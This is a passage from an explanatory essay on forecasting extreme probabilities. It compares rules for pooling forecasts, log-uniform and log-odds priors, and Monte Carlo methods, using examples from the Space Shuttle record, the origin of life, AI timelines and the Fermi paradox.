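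Another common scoring rule uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, and the penalty is infinite for someone who says 0% and is wrong. Since 19% of the forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, Friedman and colleagues had to change the zeros to 1% before they could use this rule. The average forecast was made only 76 days before its question closed. We can't learn from these results whether anyone can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction this century from a 1 in a million chance.

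Philip Tetlock, who worked on both this research and the 2022 tournament, has acknowledged that limit. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes a 2013 article in which he and Nassim Taleb wrote that nobody had worked out how to run a tournament for probabilities between 0.00000001% and 1%. Checking whether someone's one-in-a-million forecasts come true that often would take millions of forecasts.

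The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for ways around this problem. Morris describes plans to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves when they compare tiny probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. Another idea is to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning, instead of asking for a number. A year later, Karger still told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

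Some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, we should treat the lower forecast as if it were the higher one. That makes sense if the errors could go either way. But if people mostly exaggerate tiny risks, as they may when a survey makes them think hard about one, raising the forecast exaggerates the risk further.

### Combining estimates that are far apart

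Someone who asks several people for a probability has to turn their answers into one number, or at least decide how much weight to give each. When the answers differ by orders of magnitude, the choice of rule for combining them can determine the result.

If one adviser puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 10 million, the arithmetic mean of their estimates is about 5%.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the two advisers' odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 9,999,999. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives odds of about 1 to 9,487, or a probability of about 1 in 9,500. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, so the result is halfway between the advisers' odds on a logarithmic scale.

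The table applies both rules with the stakes of Example B, where a $1 million precaution would prevent a $10 billion disaster. The second row shows what happens if the more relaxed adviser says 1 in a trillion instead.

| The advisers' estimates | Arithmetic mean | Expected loss | Geometric mean of odds | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 and 1 in 10 million | 5% | $500 million | 1 in 9,500 | $1.05 million |
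| 1 in 10 and 1 in a trillion | 5% | $500 million | 1 in 3 million | $3,300 |

With the arithmetic mean, the operator should buy the precaution in both cases, even at hundreds of times the price. With the geometric mean, the precaution is barely worth buying in the first case and not worth buying in the second.

The argument for the arithmetic mean assumes that one of the advisers is right and you have no idea which. There is then a 50% chance that the risk is 10% and a 50% chance that it is almost zero, so the overall risk is about 5%. The drawback is that the lower estimate hardly affects the result. In a group of 100 people, one person who says 50% keeps the mean at 0.5% or more, even if the other 99 are sure that the disaster can't happen.

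The geometric mean of odds gives the low estimate as much weight as the high one, and it handles new evidence more consistently. If both advisers learn something that multiplies the odds of disaster by ten, the geometric mean comes out the same whether you combine their estimates before or after the update. The arithmetic mean does not, since updating the arithmetic mean of 5% gives 34%, while averaging the advisers' updated estimates gives 26%. But a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero whatever everyone else thinks, and several people in the tournament answered zero.

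Forecasting research mostly favours working with odds. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) lists weighted averages of log odds among the methods for combining a crowd's forecasts. The team that won the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament, whose data Friedman and colleagues used, gave more weight to people with better records. It then "extremized" the pooled forecast, meaning that it pushed it further from 50%. The usual reason is that each person knows something the others don't, so the group has grounds to be more confident than its average member.

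Applying that method to catastrophes without evidence that it works there would be a mistake. Doubling the logarithm of the odds, for instance, would turn 1 in 9,500 into 1 in 90 million, which is lower than either adviser's estimate. Weighting people by their records also requires records relevant to the question.

The tournament's headline results used medians, which a single wild answer can't change much. The institute found that taking the median improved accuracy on the short-term questions by about one standard deviation. But a median can also fail to reflect the views of a large minority. If 51 people say 1 in 10 million and 49 say 1 in 10, the median is 1 in 10 million.

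The choice of rule matters less with many forecasters than with the two advisers in the example, but it still matters a lot. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the usual rules on the tournament's data and finds that the highest result is 12 to 179 times the lowest, depending on the category of risk.

The better rule depends largely on why people disagree. If they are all making noisy guesses at the same quantity, and their errors in orders of magnitude are about equal in either direction, the geometric mean of odds is a sensible way to cancel the errors. If they have incompatible pictures of how the world works, at most one of which is right, the arithmetic mean makes more sense. Karger's follow-up project traced the disagreement about AI to long-term expectations and basic differences in worldview, which points to the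 second explanation. That favours the arithmetic mean for decisions about AI risk, provided that everyone's estimate deserves to be included.

### The Space Shuttle

The disagreement Feynman described between NASA's engineers and managers got a clear test, which is rare for disagreements of this size. The Shuttle flew 135 times before the programme ended in 2011, and NASA lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

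If the risk was the same on every flight, we can work out how likely that record was under each estimate, and under the two ways of combining them:

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of exactly two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 24% |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 in 200 | 0.68 | 12% |
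| Geometric mean of odds | 1 in 3,100 | 0.04 | 1 in 1,100 |

The engineers' estimate was close and the managers' was far too low. Feynman was writing after the Challenger disaster, which may have influenced what the engineers told him, so it is fairer to leave out the first 25 flights. That leaves one loss in 110 flights. The chance of exactly one loss was 37% on the engineers' figure and about 1 in 900 on the managers', so the later record was still more than 300 times as likely on the engineers' figure.

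The arithmetic mean also did far better than the geometric mean of odds, but only because the higher estimate happened to be right. People remember the Shuttle because it failed, and a project that flew safely despite its engineers' fears would not have led to a famous inquiry. Well-known cases therefore make high estimates look more reliable than they are.

The Shuttle's record could settle the argument only because one side predicted that losses would be fairly common. If the dispute had been between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, 135 flights would have been almost useless for settling it. The chance of no losses would have been 99.9% on the higher estimate and 99.999% on the lower one.

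## The log-uniform prior

Bounds and expert opinions don't determine how much probability to give each value between the bounds. The log-uniform prior spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude, and there is a good argument for using it when someone has no idea of a quantity's scale. But it can turn carelessly chosen bounds into precise-looking answers.

### The formulas

Call the lower bound a, the upper bound b and the unknown quantity X. The prior treats the logarithm of X as equally likely to fall anywhere between the logarithms of a and b. The probability that X is at most x is therefore the share of the logarithmic distance from a to b that lies below x:

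P(X ≤ x) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, but any other base gives the same ratio. The probability density, which measures how tightly probability is packed around each value, is the rate at which this expression grows as x increases. Since ln(x/a) grows at the rate 1/x,

density = 1 / (x ln(b/a))

The density falls as x rises because higher orders of magnitude are wider on a linear scale. The interval from 100 to 1,000 has the same total probability as the interval from 1 to 10 but is 100 times as wide.

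The median is the value of x at which the cumulative probability reaches one half. That requires ln(x/a) to be half of ln(b/a), so the median is √(ab), the logarithmic midpoint. To get the mean, multiply each value x by its density and add up the results over the whole range. The x cancels the 1/x, which leaves a constant 1/ln(b/a) over a range of length b − a:

mean = (b − a) / ln(b/a)

On a range from 1 to 1,000, the median is 32 and the mean is 145. On Example A's range, from 1 to 10¹⁰, the median requirement is 100,000 and the mean is about 430 million. The requirement has only a 14% chance of being higher than the mean.

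### Solving Example A

Growth covers one of the ten orders of magnitude each year, so under the log-uniform prior the chance of success within t years is t/10. The chance of success within four years is therefore 40%, and the median time to success is five years.

Other priors on the same range give very different answers. One is uniform over the requirement itself. Another is uniform over the share of the necessary computation that the project has already tried, which lies between 1 in 10¹⁰ and 1.

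| What the forecaster treats as equally likely | Success within one year | Success within four years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value of the requirement | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in a million | 9.7 years |
| Every order of magnitude | 10% | 40% | 5 years |
| Every value of the share already tried | 90% | 99.99% | 4 months |

All three forecasters know the same two bounds. The log-uniform prior has the advantage of giving the same forecast whether it is applied to the requirement or to the share, because the reciprocal of a log-uniform quantity is also log-uniform.

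The mean waiting time under the log-uniform prior is also five years. But the mean requirement, 430 million times the computation already tried, takes 8.6 years to reach. A planner who calculates the mean requirement and then estimates when the project will reach it gets a date more than three years later than the mean date.

Suppose that four years pass and the project keeps failing. The failures rule out the lowest four orders of magnitude. They don't favour any of the other six over another, because the project was certain to fail in those years if the true value lies in any of the six. Each of the six had a 10% probability, for a total of 60%, so each now has a probability of 1/6. The chance of success in the fifth year has risen from 10% to 17%, and the median is now three more years away. With the prior that is uniform on the ordinary scale, the chance of success in the fifth year is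 only about 1 in 110,000, and the median is still 9.7 years from the start.

If the log-uniform forecaster keeps seeing failures, the chance of success in the coming year rises each year, reaching 100% in the tenth. This is reasonable only if the upper bound is certain. If the forecaster had reserved a 20% chance that no amount of computation would be enough, and spread the remaining 80% evenly over the ten years, the chance of success in the fifth year would be 12% after four failures. The chance that the project can never succeed would have grown to 29%, and after nine failures it would be 71%.

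Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* doesn't use an upper bound. It forecasts when AI will be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, and models research as a series of trials with the same unknown chance of success. In some versions, a trial is a given percentage increase in research effort or computing power. Davidson chose percentages over fixed amounts because he didn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort required, which is also the reason for using a log-uniform prior. But in his model, every failure is evidence that the task is hard, so it lowers the chance of success in the next trial. If we start Example A with a 10% chance in the first year and use Davidson's preferred settings, four failures reduce the chance for the fifth year to 7%. Under the log-uniform prior, the same failures raise it to 17%, because a forecaster who trusts the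 upper bound expects the project to succeed before reaching it, and each failure leaves fewer years in which that can happen.

### The argument from units

The main argument for the log-uniform prior is that a person who knows nothing about a quantity's scale shouldn't reach different conclusions by changing the units. Harold Jeffreys proposed this prior, a density proportional to 1/x, for positive parameters in the 1930s, and Jaynes derived it from a thought experiment in *Prior Probabilities* (1968).

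Two observers want to estimate the rate of an event, but their watches run at different speeds. If the rate is λ by the first watch, it is qλ by the second, where q is a constant. A small interval around λ on the first scale corresponds to an interval around qλ on the second that is q times as wide. Both intervals describe the same possibility, so they must have the same probability. If the first observer's density is f and the second's is g, then f(λ) = q g(qλ).

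Both observers are equally ignorant, so they should use the same density, which means that f(λ) = q f(qλ). Setting λ to 1 gives f(q) = f(1)/q, so the density must be proportional to 1 divided by the rate. A flat density doesn't satisfy the first equation, since no constant other than zero equals q times itself.

The argument applies only to quantities that get multiplied by a constant when the units change. Jaynes points out that being positive isn't enough, because a formula can turn any number into a positive one. The argument applies to a rate of disasters per year. The chance of disaster in a single run, as in Example B, has no units, so the argument supports a log-uniform prior there only by analogy.

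A more basic problem is that the result isn't a proper probability distribution. There are infinitely many orders of magnitude between zero and infinity, so if each has the same probability, the total is either zero or infinite, never 1. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) accepts that Jeffreys's rule is the only one unaffected by a change of scale, but reports that many people distrust it because it breaks the standard axioms of probability. The usual remedy is to cut the range off at both ends. *Precise interpretations of traditional fine-tuning measures* (2024), a physics paper that does this, notes that the resulting prior can't include zero. If the quantity could be zero, that possibility needs its own probability.

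Jaynes did not think the infinite range mattered much in practice, because nobody is so ignorant of scale that a change from the size of an atom to the size of a galaxy would make no difference to their problem. He held that the argument still works within whatever range a person is ignorant about. But someone who knows the bounds of that range already knows something about the scale. They can convert the bounds to new units along with everything else, and then any prior gives consistent answers in all units. So the argument is a good reason to treat neighbouring orders of magnitude alike in the middle of a wide range. It is a much weaker reason to give an extreme value as much probability as a central one, and it doesn't determine where the range should end.

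### Christiano and a critic

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended the log-uniform prior in the comments under *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, a post about a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. The forecast includes an estimate that about 10⁴³ FLOP would be enough to produce intelligence by rerunning evolution. A critic asked what use this number was, since nobody will have that much computation soon, and whether anything would change if it were 10⁶⁰.

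Christiano replied that the probabilities would change. If 10⁴³ FLOP is enough and 10²³ is not, there are twenty orders of magnitude in between, and each gets 5%. That gives an even chance that 10³³ is enough, and a 20% chance that the threshold falls within the next four orders of magnitude. If the range were about forty orders of magnitude wide, each would get only 2.5%. He called the 20% "a fine prima facie estimate" for someone with no other information, but didn't think anyone would ever rely on this consideration alone. He would use the same rule for almost any unknown number between two bounds, including the mass of a random object in the universe.

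The critic objected that an upper bound for one method is weak evidence about another. He or she thought it strange to give brute-force evolution a 20% chance of working with only four orders of magnitude more computation than we have now. Larger neural networks might well work with that much, but 10⁴³ was not an estimate for neural networks. The critic also argued that programmers often make a method ten times as efficient, but that a ten-billion-fold improvement almost always comes from switching to a different kind of method, for which the old estimate is no guide. Christiano disagreed. In his experience with algorithms, reductions such as from 10⁴⁰ to 10³⁰ are routine, and the computation one method needs is often a useful guide to how much a very different method needs.

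Christiano is right that the bound is relevant. The quantity is the least computation that any method needs, so it can't be more than what a working method uses. If rerunning evolution would succeed with 10⁴³ FLOP, higher values are ruled out, and any probability placed on them has to move to lower values. But the critic is right that the bound doesn't determine how to spread that probability among the lower values. Someone who knows a lot about neural networks and little about evolution should estimate each separately and weigh the two estimates, which is likely to give an uneven distribution.

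The critic's question about 10⁶⁰ is also a good test of whether someone really believes in a log-uniform prior. Moving the upper bound from 10⁴³ to 10⁶⁰ cuts the probability for the next four orders of magnitude from 20% to 11%. Many people would feel that a fact about unreachable amounts of computation shouldn't nearly halve their forecast for the near future, and those who do don't really hold a log-uniform prior.

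### How much depends on the bounds

Example A has the same weakness. If the highest possible requirement is 10²⁰ instead of 10¹⁰, the chance of success within four years falls from 40% to 20%, though nothing about the first four years has changed.

In Example B, the answer depends almost entirely on the upper bound. With the original bounds, the log-uniform prior gives a mean chance of disaster of about 1 in 1,400, which is above the threshold of 1 in 10,000, so the operator should buy the precaution. If the upper bound is 1 in 1,000 instead, the mean drops to about 1 in 11,500 and the operator should not buy it. The lower bound would have to fall from 1 in 100 million to less than 1 in 10⁴⁵ to change the decision.

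If the mean is what matters, most of the effort should therefore go into estimating the upper bound. Both bounds matter equally for the median, because moving either one by two orders of magnitude moves the median by one.

### A test on the origin of life

Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, and many people have taken this as evidence that life starts easily. In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, Spiegel and Turner (2011) asked how much of that conclusion comes from the evidence and how much from the prior.

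They assumed that life starts on Earth-like planets at an unknown rate λ per billion years, so the chance that it starts within t billion years is 1 − e^(−λt). They also allowed for a selection effect. Intelligent life took nearly four billion years to evolve on Earth. If it always takes about that long, then people can only find themselves on a planet where life began early, even if life rarely begins early.

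In the more optimistic of their realistic cases, life began within 0.2 billion years of the Earth becoming habitable, and had to begin within 3 billion years for us to exist now. Such an early start was almost certain if the rate is very high. If the rate is very low, life was equally likely to begin at any point in the 3 billion years, so the chance of this was 0.2/3, or 1 in 15. The evidence can therefore favour a high rate over a low one by a factor of 15 at most.

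Spiegel and Turner tried three priors for the rate at which life starts. The highest rate was once in a million years under all three. The lowest was once in a trillion years, except under the uniform prior, where it was zero. The table shows the chance that life starts less often than once in a billion years. The 12% is their figure, and the rest follow from their formula.

| What the prior treats as equally likely | Chance before the evidence | Chance after the evidence |
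|---|---|---|
| Every rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Every order of magnitude | 50% | 12% |
| Every average waiting time | 99.9% | 99.4% |

Two of the priors practically determine the answer in advance, in opposite directions. The evidence makes much difference only with the log-uniform prior, which Spiegel and Turner thought the most suitable because it represents ignorance of the scale. They argued that an earlier analysis by Lineweaver and Davis found life to be common mainly because it implicitly used a prior close to the one in the first row.

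But the log-uniform result depends on the lowest rate considered. The lower bound in the table corresponds to life arising at roughly one star in 200. Spiegel and Turner also considered bounds of once per galaxy and once in the observable universe, which are 8 and 19 orders of magnitude lower. By their formula, these bounds raise the 12% to about 24% and 38%, respectively.

Later researchers tried to make the result less dependent on the prior. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) compared a fast origin of life directly with a slow one. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) repeated the comparison after geneticists had dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago. The evidence now favoured a fast origin by about 13 to 1. Kipping cautions that the date may be wrong,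 and that planets like Earth may be rare even if life starts easily on them.

The 13 to 1 ratio measures the strength of the evidence, but we need a prior to turn it into a probability. With even prior odds, the probability of a fast origin is 93%. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) also starts with even odds between a very fast and a very slow process, and reaches a probability of more than 91% by a different argument. But a log-uniform prior with the lowest of Spiegel and Turner's bounds has 22 orders of magnitude below a rate of once in a billion years and only three above, so the prior odds are 22 to 3 against a fast origin. With that prior, the same evidence gives a fast origin a probability of only 64%.

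So better evidence has not settled the matter. *Beyond Mediocrity* (Balbi and Lingam, 2023) also found that the choice of prior influenced the result most. In October 2026, *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman) again concluded that life's early start on Earth doesn't rule out life being very rare.

### When the exponent is uncertain too

Sometimes nobody knows even roughly how many orders of magnitude the range should cover. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki, 2016) discusses the chance that intelligent life arises on a given planet. The observable universe has about 10²¹ rocky planets, so we are probably not alone in it if the chance is above 1 in 10²¹. The physicist Max Tegmark argued that the chance could just as well be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ or far less, and that a log-uniform prior therefore makes it likely that we are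 alone.

Lacki objects that this argument has no natural lower bound. Physics allows a bound as low as 1 in 10 to the power of 10¹²². A log-uniform prior that extends that far gives so little probability to aliens that someone who held it could never come to believe in them. Even after apparently meeting one, the person would think a hoax or a hallucination far more likely.

His alternative starts from why the chance is so uncertain. Suppose intelligence needs N independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met. The chance p of intelligence on one planet is then ½ to the power N, which is about 1 in 1,000 for ten conditions and about 1 in 10³⁰ for a hundred. If we don't know the order of magnitude of N, we should give each order of magnitude equal probability. That makes the prior uniform in ln N, and because N is proportional to −ln p, it is also uniform in ln(−ln p). Lacki's "log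 log" prior uses ln(1 − ln p) instead, since the extra 1 keeps the formula finite when p is 1.

The table compares the two priors' probabilities that the chance is above 1 in 10²¹:

| Lowest chance considered | Log-uniform prior | Log log prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 21% | 72% |
| 1 in 10 to the power of a billion | 1 in 48 million | 18% |
| 1 in 10 to the power of 10¹²² | 2 in 10¹²¹ | 1.4% |

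Lacki based his main estimate on the number of possible genomes and got an 18% chance that aliens exist in the observable universe. His other assumptions gave probabilities between 1.4% and 47%. That range is still wide, but evidence could change the mind of someone who started with any probability in it.

The log log prior is also odd, because it favours chances close to 1. Of the 18% in the middle row, about 8 percentage points come from the possibility that intelligence arises on more than one planet in a hundred. Anyone who considers that implausible, given that we have seen no sign of aliens, should lower the 18%.

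The log log prior makes most sense when a quantity results from an unknown number of multiplications. Christiano made a similar exception to his own rule. If a task were possible with 2^(2¹⁰⁰) FLOP but not with 2^(2¹⁰), he would put the median nearer to 2^(2⁵⁰) than to 2^(2⁹⁹), the log-uniform median. Example A doesn't need this prior because its range is known to span ten orders of magnitude.

### Probabilities close to 1

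A log-uniform prior on a probability is spread over a scale that separates values near 0 finely but not values near 1, since everything from 10% to 100% falls within a single order of magnitude. This matters little in Example B, where the chance of disaster is at most 1%, but a great deal for a question like extinction from AI, where experts' estimates run from tiny values to near certainty.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe lies between 0.1% and 99.9%. A log-uniform prior on that chance gives a 10% probability that catastrophe is more likely than not. But the chance of survival has the same bounds, and a log-uniform prior on it gives a 90% probability that catastrophe is more likely than not. This inconsistency is serious because the range gives no reason to put the prior on one chance rather than the other.

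Spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the odds solves this. The resulting prior treats probabilities near 1 the same way as those near 0, and gives 50% under both descriptions. For small probabilities it is nearly the same as the log-uniform prior, because a probability of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9,999, which is almost the same ratio.

Jaynes reached the same scale by imagining a population whose members hold every possible view about the chance of some event. Giving them all the same new evidence multiplies each person's odds by the same factor. He defined complete ignorance as the state in which this leaves the distribution of opinion unchanged. Multiplying the odds shifts their logarithm by a fixed amount, and only a uniform distribution over the log-odds stays the same after every such shift. In terms of the probability θ, the density is proportional to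 1/(θ(1 − θ)). Like the density for rates, it needs bounds before it can integrate to 1.

This density rises steeply towards 0 and 1, which suits events that happen either almost always or almost never. Jaynes borrowed an example from chemistry. If a sample of an unknown compound dissolves in water, a chemist will be confident that the next sample will dissolve too. A prior that treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives only a two-thirds chance that it will.

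### When another shape is better

People rarely know only the upper and lower bounds of a quantity. Take the compute needed to match the human brain, with a log-uniform prior from 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, to 10²² FLOP/s, roughly the limit set by energy. This prior gives only a 22% chance that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, while Carlsmith thought it more likely than not. The prior leaves out most of what he learned from the biology. Many other quantities should also have a peaked distribution, because they are products of several uncertain factors, and the extremes require all of the factors to be extreme at once.

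When the evidence points to a central value, the usual choice is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Two numbers determine it, such as a median and a 90th percentile. But it has no bounds, and when the uncertainty is very wide, its tails can be absurd. Suppose we take Carlsmith's figures as a 50% chance that the requirement is at most 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a 10% chance that it exceeds 10²¹. The lognormal that fits them also gives a 10% chance that 10⁹ FLOP/s would be enough, and its mean is about 10⁴⁰, eighteen orders of magnitude above the energy limit. Anyone who plans to use the mean should first cut off the tails where the evidence rules them out.

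A mixture assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses and gives the quantity a separate distribution under each. It is better when the evidence concerns distinct possibilities, as in the critic's point about evolution and neural networks. It can also include a hypothesis under which the project never succeeds. Davidson's central estimate, for example, starts with a 10% chance that human-level AI is impossible.

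The table applies these alternatives to Example A. The lognormal has a median of 100,000 and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The mixture represents the views of a forecaster who thinks there is a 40% chance that the current method needs at most 100 times more computation, and a 60% chance that the project will have to use a different method that needs between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ times as much. Both parts are log-uniform.

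| Prior | Success within four years | Success in the fifth year, after four failures | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 40% | 17% | 5 years |
| Log-uniform, with a 20% chance of never succeeding | 32% | 12% | 6.3 years |
| Lognormal | 31% | 28% | 5 years |
| Mixture of two methods | 40% | 0% | 7.5 years |

The log-uniform prior and the mixture give the same figure for the first four years, so a sponsor who asked only for that figure couldn't tell them apart. But after four failures, one forecaster would expect the project to succeed within about three years, and the other would be certain that it won't.

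## Carrying wide uncertainty through a model

Examples A and B each have a single uncertain quantity, but most real estimates combine several. After choosing a distribution for each one, the analyst still has to work out what the distributions together imply about the answer, and multiplying the best guesses doesn't do that.

### Monte Carlo simulation

The usual tool is Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from that input's distribution, runs the model with those values and records the result, then repeats this thousands of times. If the answer falls below some threshold in 30% of the runs, the chance that it is below the threshold is about 30%. To draw from a log-uniform prior between 1 and 10¹⁰, the computer picks an exponent uniformly between 0 and 10 and raises 10 to that power.

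In the toy calculation from the first section, the chance of an empty galaxy was 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ with point estimates for the nine factors, and 21% when Sandberg and colleagues drew the factors at random.

The gap is so large because a factor can be at most twice its midpoint of 0.1 but can be ten or a hundred times smaller, so low draws lower the product much further than high draws can raise it. In the median run, the galaxy should have about nine inhabited stars, and in a quarter of runs it should have fewer than one. The average is still 100 because a few runs produce thousands.

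Simulation is good at estimating probabilities but can be bad at estimating means. Ten thousand draws are enough to estimate the 21% to within about one percentage point. But the lognormal prior for Example A has a median of 100,000 and a mean of about 4 billion, and half of that mean comes from values that turn up roughly once in half a million draws. A simulation with 10,000 draws would probably miss all of them and give a mean that is far too low. It is safer to use an exact formula for the mean where one exists.

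### The Fermi paradox

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each one should have produced many civilizations, yet we see no sign of any. The Drake equation expresses the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, N, as a product of seven factors, and people usually fill in a single best guess for each.

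Sandberg and colleagues replaced the guesses with distributions in two ways. In one, they collected the published estimates of each factor, picked one at random for each, multiplied them, and repeated the process. In 30% of the runs, N was below 1, which they treat as meaning that we are alone in the galaxy. In 10%, it was below 10⁻¹⁰, which would mean that we are alone in the observable universe.

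Published estimates of N run from 0.0003 to 100 million. None is close to 10⁻¹⁰, so the 10% comes entirely from combinations of factors that nobody had proposed. In a Q&A about the paper, Sandberg and colleagues defend the mixing. They suspect that researchers unconsciously choose factors that together give a favourite answer, and picking each factor separately prevents this. They also think the published guesses are too narrow and too optimistic, since sceptics write fewer papers about aliens.

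Their other analysis used their own judgement of what science can support:

| Factor | Range | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| New stars per year | 1 to 100 | 2 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 | 1 |
| Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 | 1 |
| Fraction of habitable planets where life begins | Almost 0 to 1 | About 200 |
| Fraction of those where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 | 3 |
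| Fraction of intelligent civilizations we could detect | 0.01 to 1 | 2 |
| Years for which a civilization stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion | 8 |

All the distributions are log-uniform except the one for the beginning of life. That one is based on a rate, the number of times life should begin on a habitable planet while it stays habitable. The time available is uncertain by about three orders of magnitude, and the volume of suitable material by 20 or more. The speed of the chemistry is uncertain by 100 or more orders of magnitude, because life may need long molecules to come together by chance, and the odds of that fall exponentially with length.

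"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives the rate at which life arises per planet a lognormal distribution with a median of one and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, so about 95% of the probability covers 200 orders of magnitude. The fraction of planets with life is 1 − e^(−rate), which is almost 1 if the rate is high and almost equal to the rate if it is low.

This analysis gives a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The mean of N is 27 million and the median is 0.32. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that an empty sky should not surprise us, and that we don't need special explanations for it, such as that aliens hide or always destroy themselves.

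### One factor with 200 orders of magnitude

Sandberg and colleagues agree that the enormous range for life's origin could produce the result by itself. When they set the other six factors to the most optimistic published values, with no uncertainty, they still got a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and 32% for the observable universe. They offer this as evidence that their other choices don't matter much, but it also means that anyone who rejects their treatment of life's origin has reason to doubt the numbers.

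Their distribution for that factor is close to a coin toss between life beginning almost everywhere and almost nowhere. By their formula, there is only a 2% chance that the fraction of habitable planets with life lies between 1% and 99%. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) explains the paper by imagining that God flips a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilizations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is 5 billion, but nobody should be puzzled to find none.

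With a distribution this wide, the answer depends more on where its centre is than on its exact width. Lumina, a company that makes modelling software, rebuilt the simulation with several versions of this one factor:

| How the model treats the fraction of planets with life | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy |
|---|---|
| Lognormal rate, as Sandberg and colleagues report it | 52% |
| Lumina's version of the same distribution | 48% |
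| Separate log-uniform ranges for time, volume and chemistry | 84% |
| Exactly 16% | 17% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1, averaging 9% | 23% |

Lumina could not explain why it got 48% instead of 52%. It probably took the standard deviation of 50 to be in natural logarithms, which makes it only 22 orders of magnitude. If so, cutting the width by more than half changed the answer by just four percentage points. The third version gives 84% because the middle of its range for the rate is about 70 orders of magnitude lower.

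Lumina considers the range for life's origin implausibly large but finds the main conclusion robust. This is true for the galaxy, because even if life began on every habitable planet, the other six ranges would leave a 10% chance that N is below 1. But the conclusion about the observable universe depends on the range for life's origin. If the fraction of habitable planets where life begins is fixed at 16%, the lowest N that the other ranges allow is about 1 in 600,000, and the chance of being alone in the observable universe drops from 38% to zero.

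With middling values for the other factors, we are alone in the observable universe only if life begins on fewer than about one in 30 trillion habitable planets. The argument requires a serious chance that life is at least that rare, but not an uncertainty of 200 orders of magnitude. Sandberg and colleagues think current chemistry can't rule out such rarity. They add that the evolution of intelligence may also be uncertain by 100 orders of magnitude, although they gave it a range of only three.

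### Multiplying factors that can't exceed 1

Four of the seven factors are fractions, which can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily close to zero. Critics object that multiplying such factors is bound to give low numbers, and that every new doubt makes them lower. If chemists thought of a second way life might begin, for example, that ought to make life more likely. But an analyst might treat it as one more thing we don't understand and widen the range, and because the fraction can't exceed 1, nearly all the extra width would be at the low end.

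Sandberg and colleagues tried to err on the side of life being common. Their median rate of one makes life nearly universal in half of the runs. In some of those runs, life arises within minutes in any suitable puddle, which they doubt anyone believes. They also raised the median rate by ten orders of magnitude, which made little difference.

This answers the charge that they chose a pessimistic centre, but not the general worry about long chains of fractions. Multiplication by itself does not bias the mean if the factors are independent, because the mean of their product is then the product of their means, however wide the ranges are. That is why both methods gave an average of 100 inhabited stars in the toy case.

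Splitting a step into parts without narrowing the ranges lowers the estimated probability, even when there is no new information. Suppose a step's probability is log-uniform between 0.01 and 1, with a median of 0.1. If the analyst splits it in two and gives each part a range from 0.1 to 1, the product has the same bounds and median as before. If each part keeps the old range of 0.01 to 1, the median drops to 0.01. Anyone building a long chain can catch this error by multiplying the ranges back together and checking that the result is believable for the whole.

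### Adding the evidence of an empty sky

The 52% leaves out the fact that we haven't seen any aliens. Sandberg and colleagues added it by giving less weight to runs in which we probably would have. How much this matters depends on what we think we would have noticed:

| What the evidence shows | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 52% |
| No civilization at 1,000 nearby stars | 53% |
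| No civilization within about 59 light years | 57% |
| No civilization that has taken over a whole galaxy, among 100,000 surveyed | 66% |
| No civilization has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% |

The last row depends on assumptions about how civilizations spread, and it is the one result that Lumina couldn't reproduce even roughly.

Evidence about a product mostly changes the estimate of the factor with the widest range. In the last row, the median fraction of planets with life falls by about 37 orders of magnitude, while the median lifetime of a civilization stays at about a million years. In this model, the silence is much stronger evidence that life rarely begins than that civilizations soon die out. Some people had drawn the second conclusion and inferred that ours will soon die out too.

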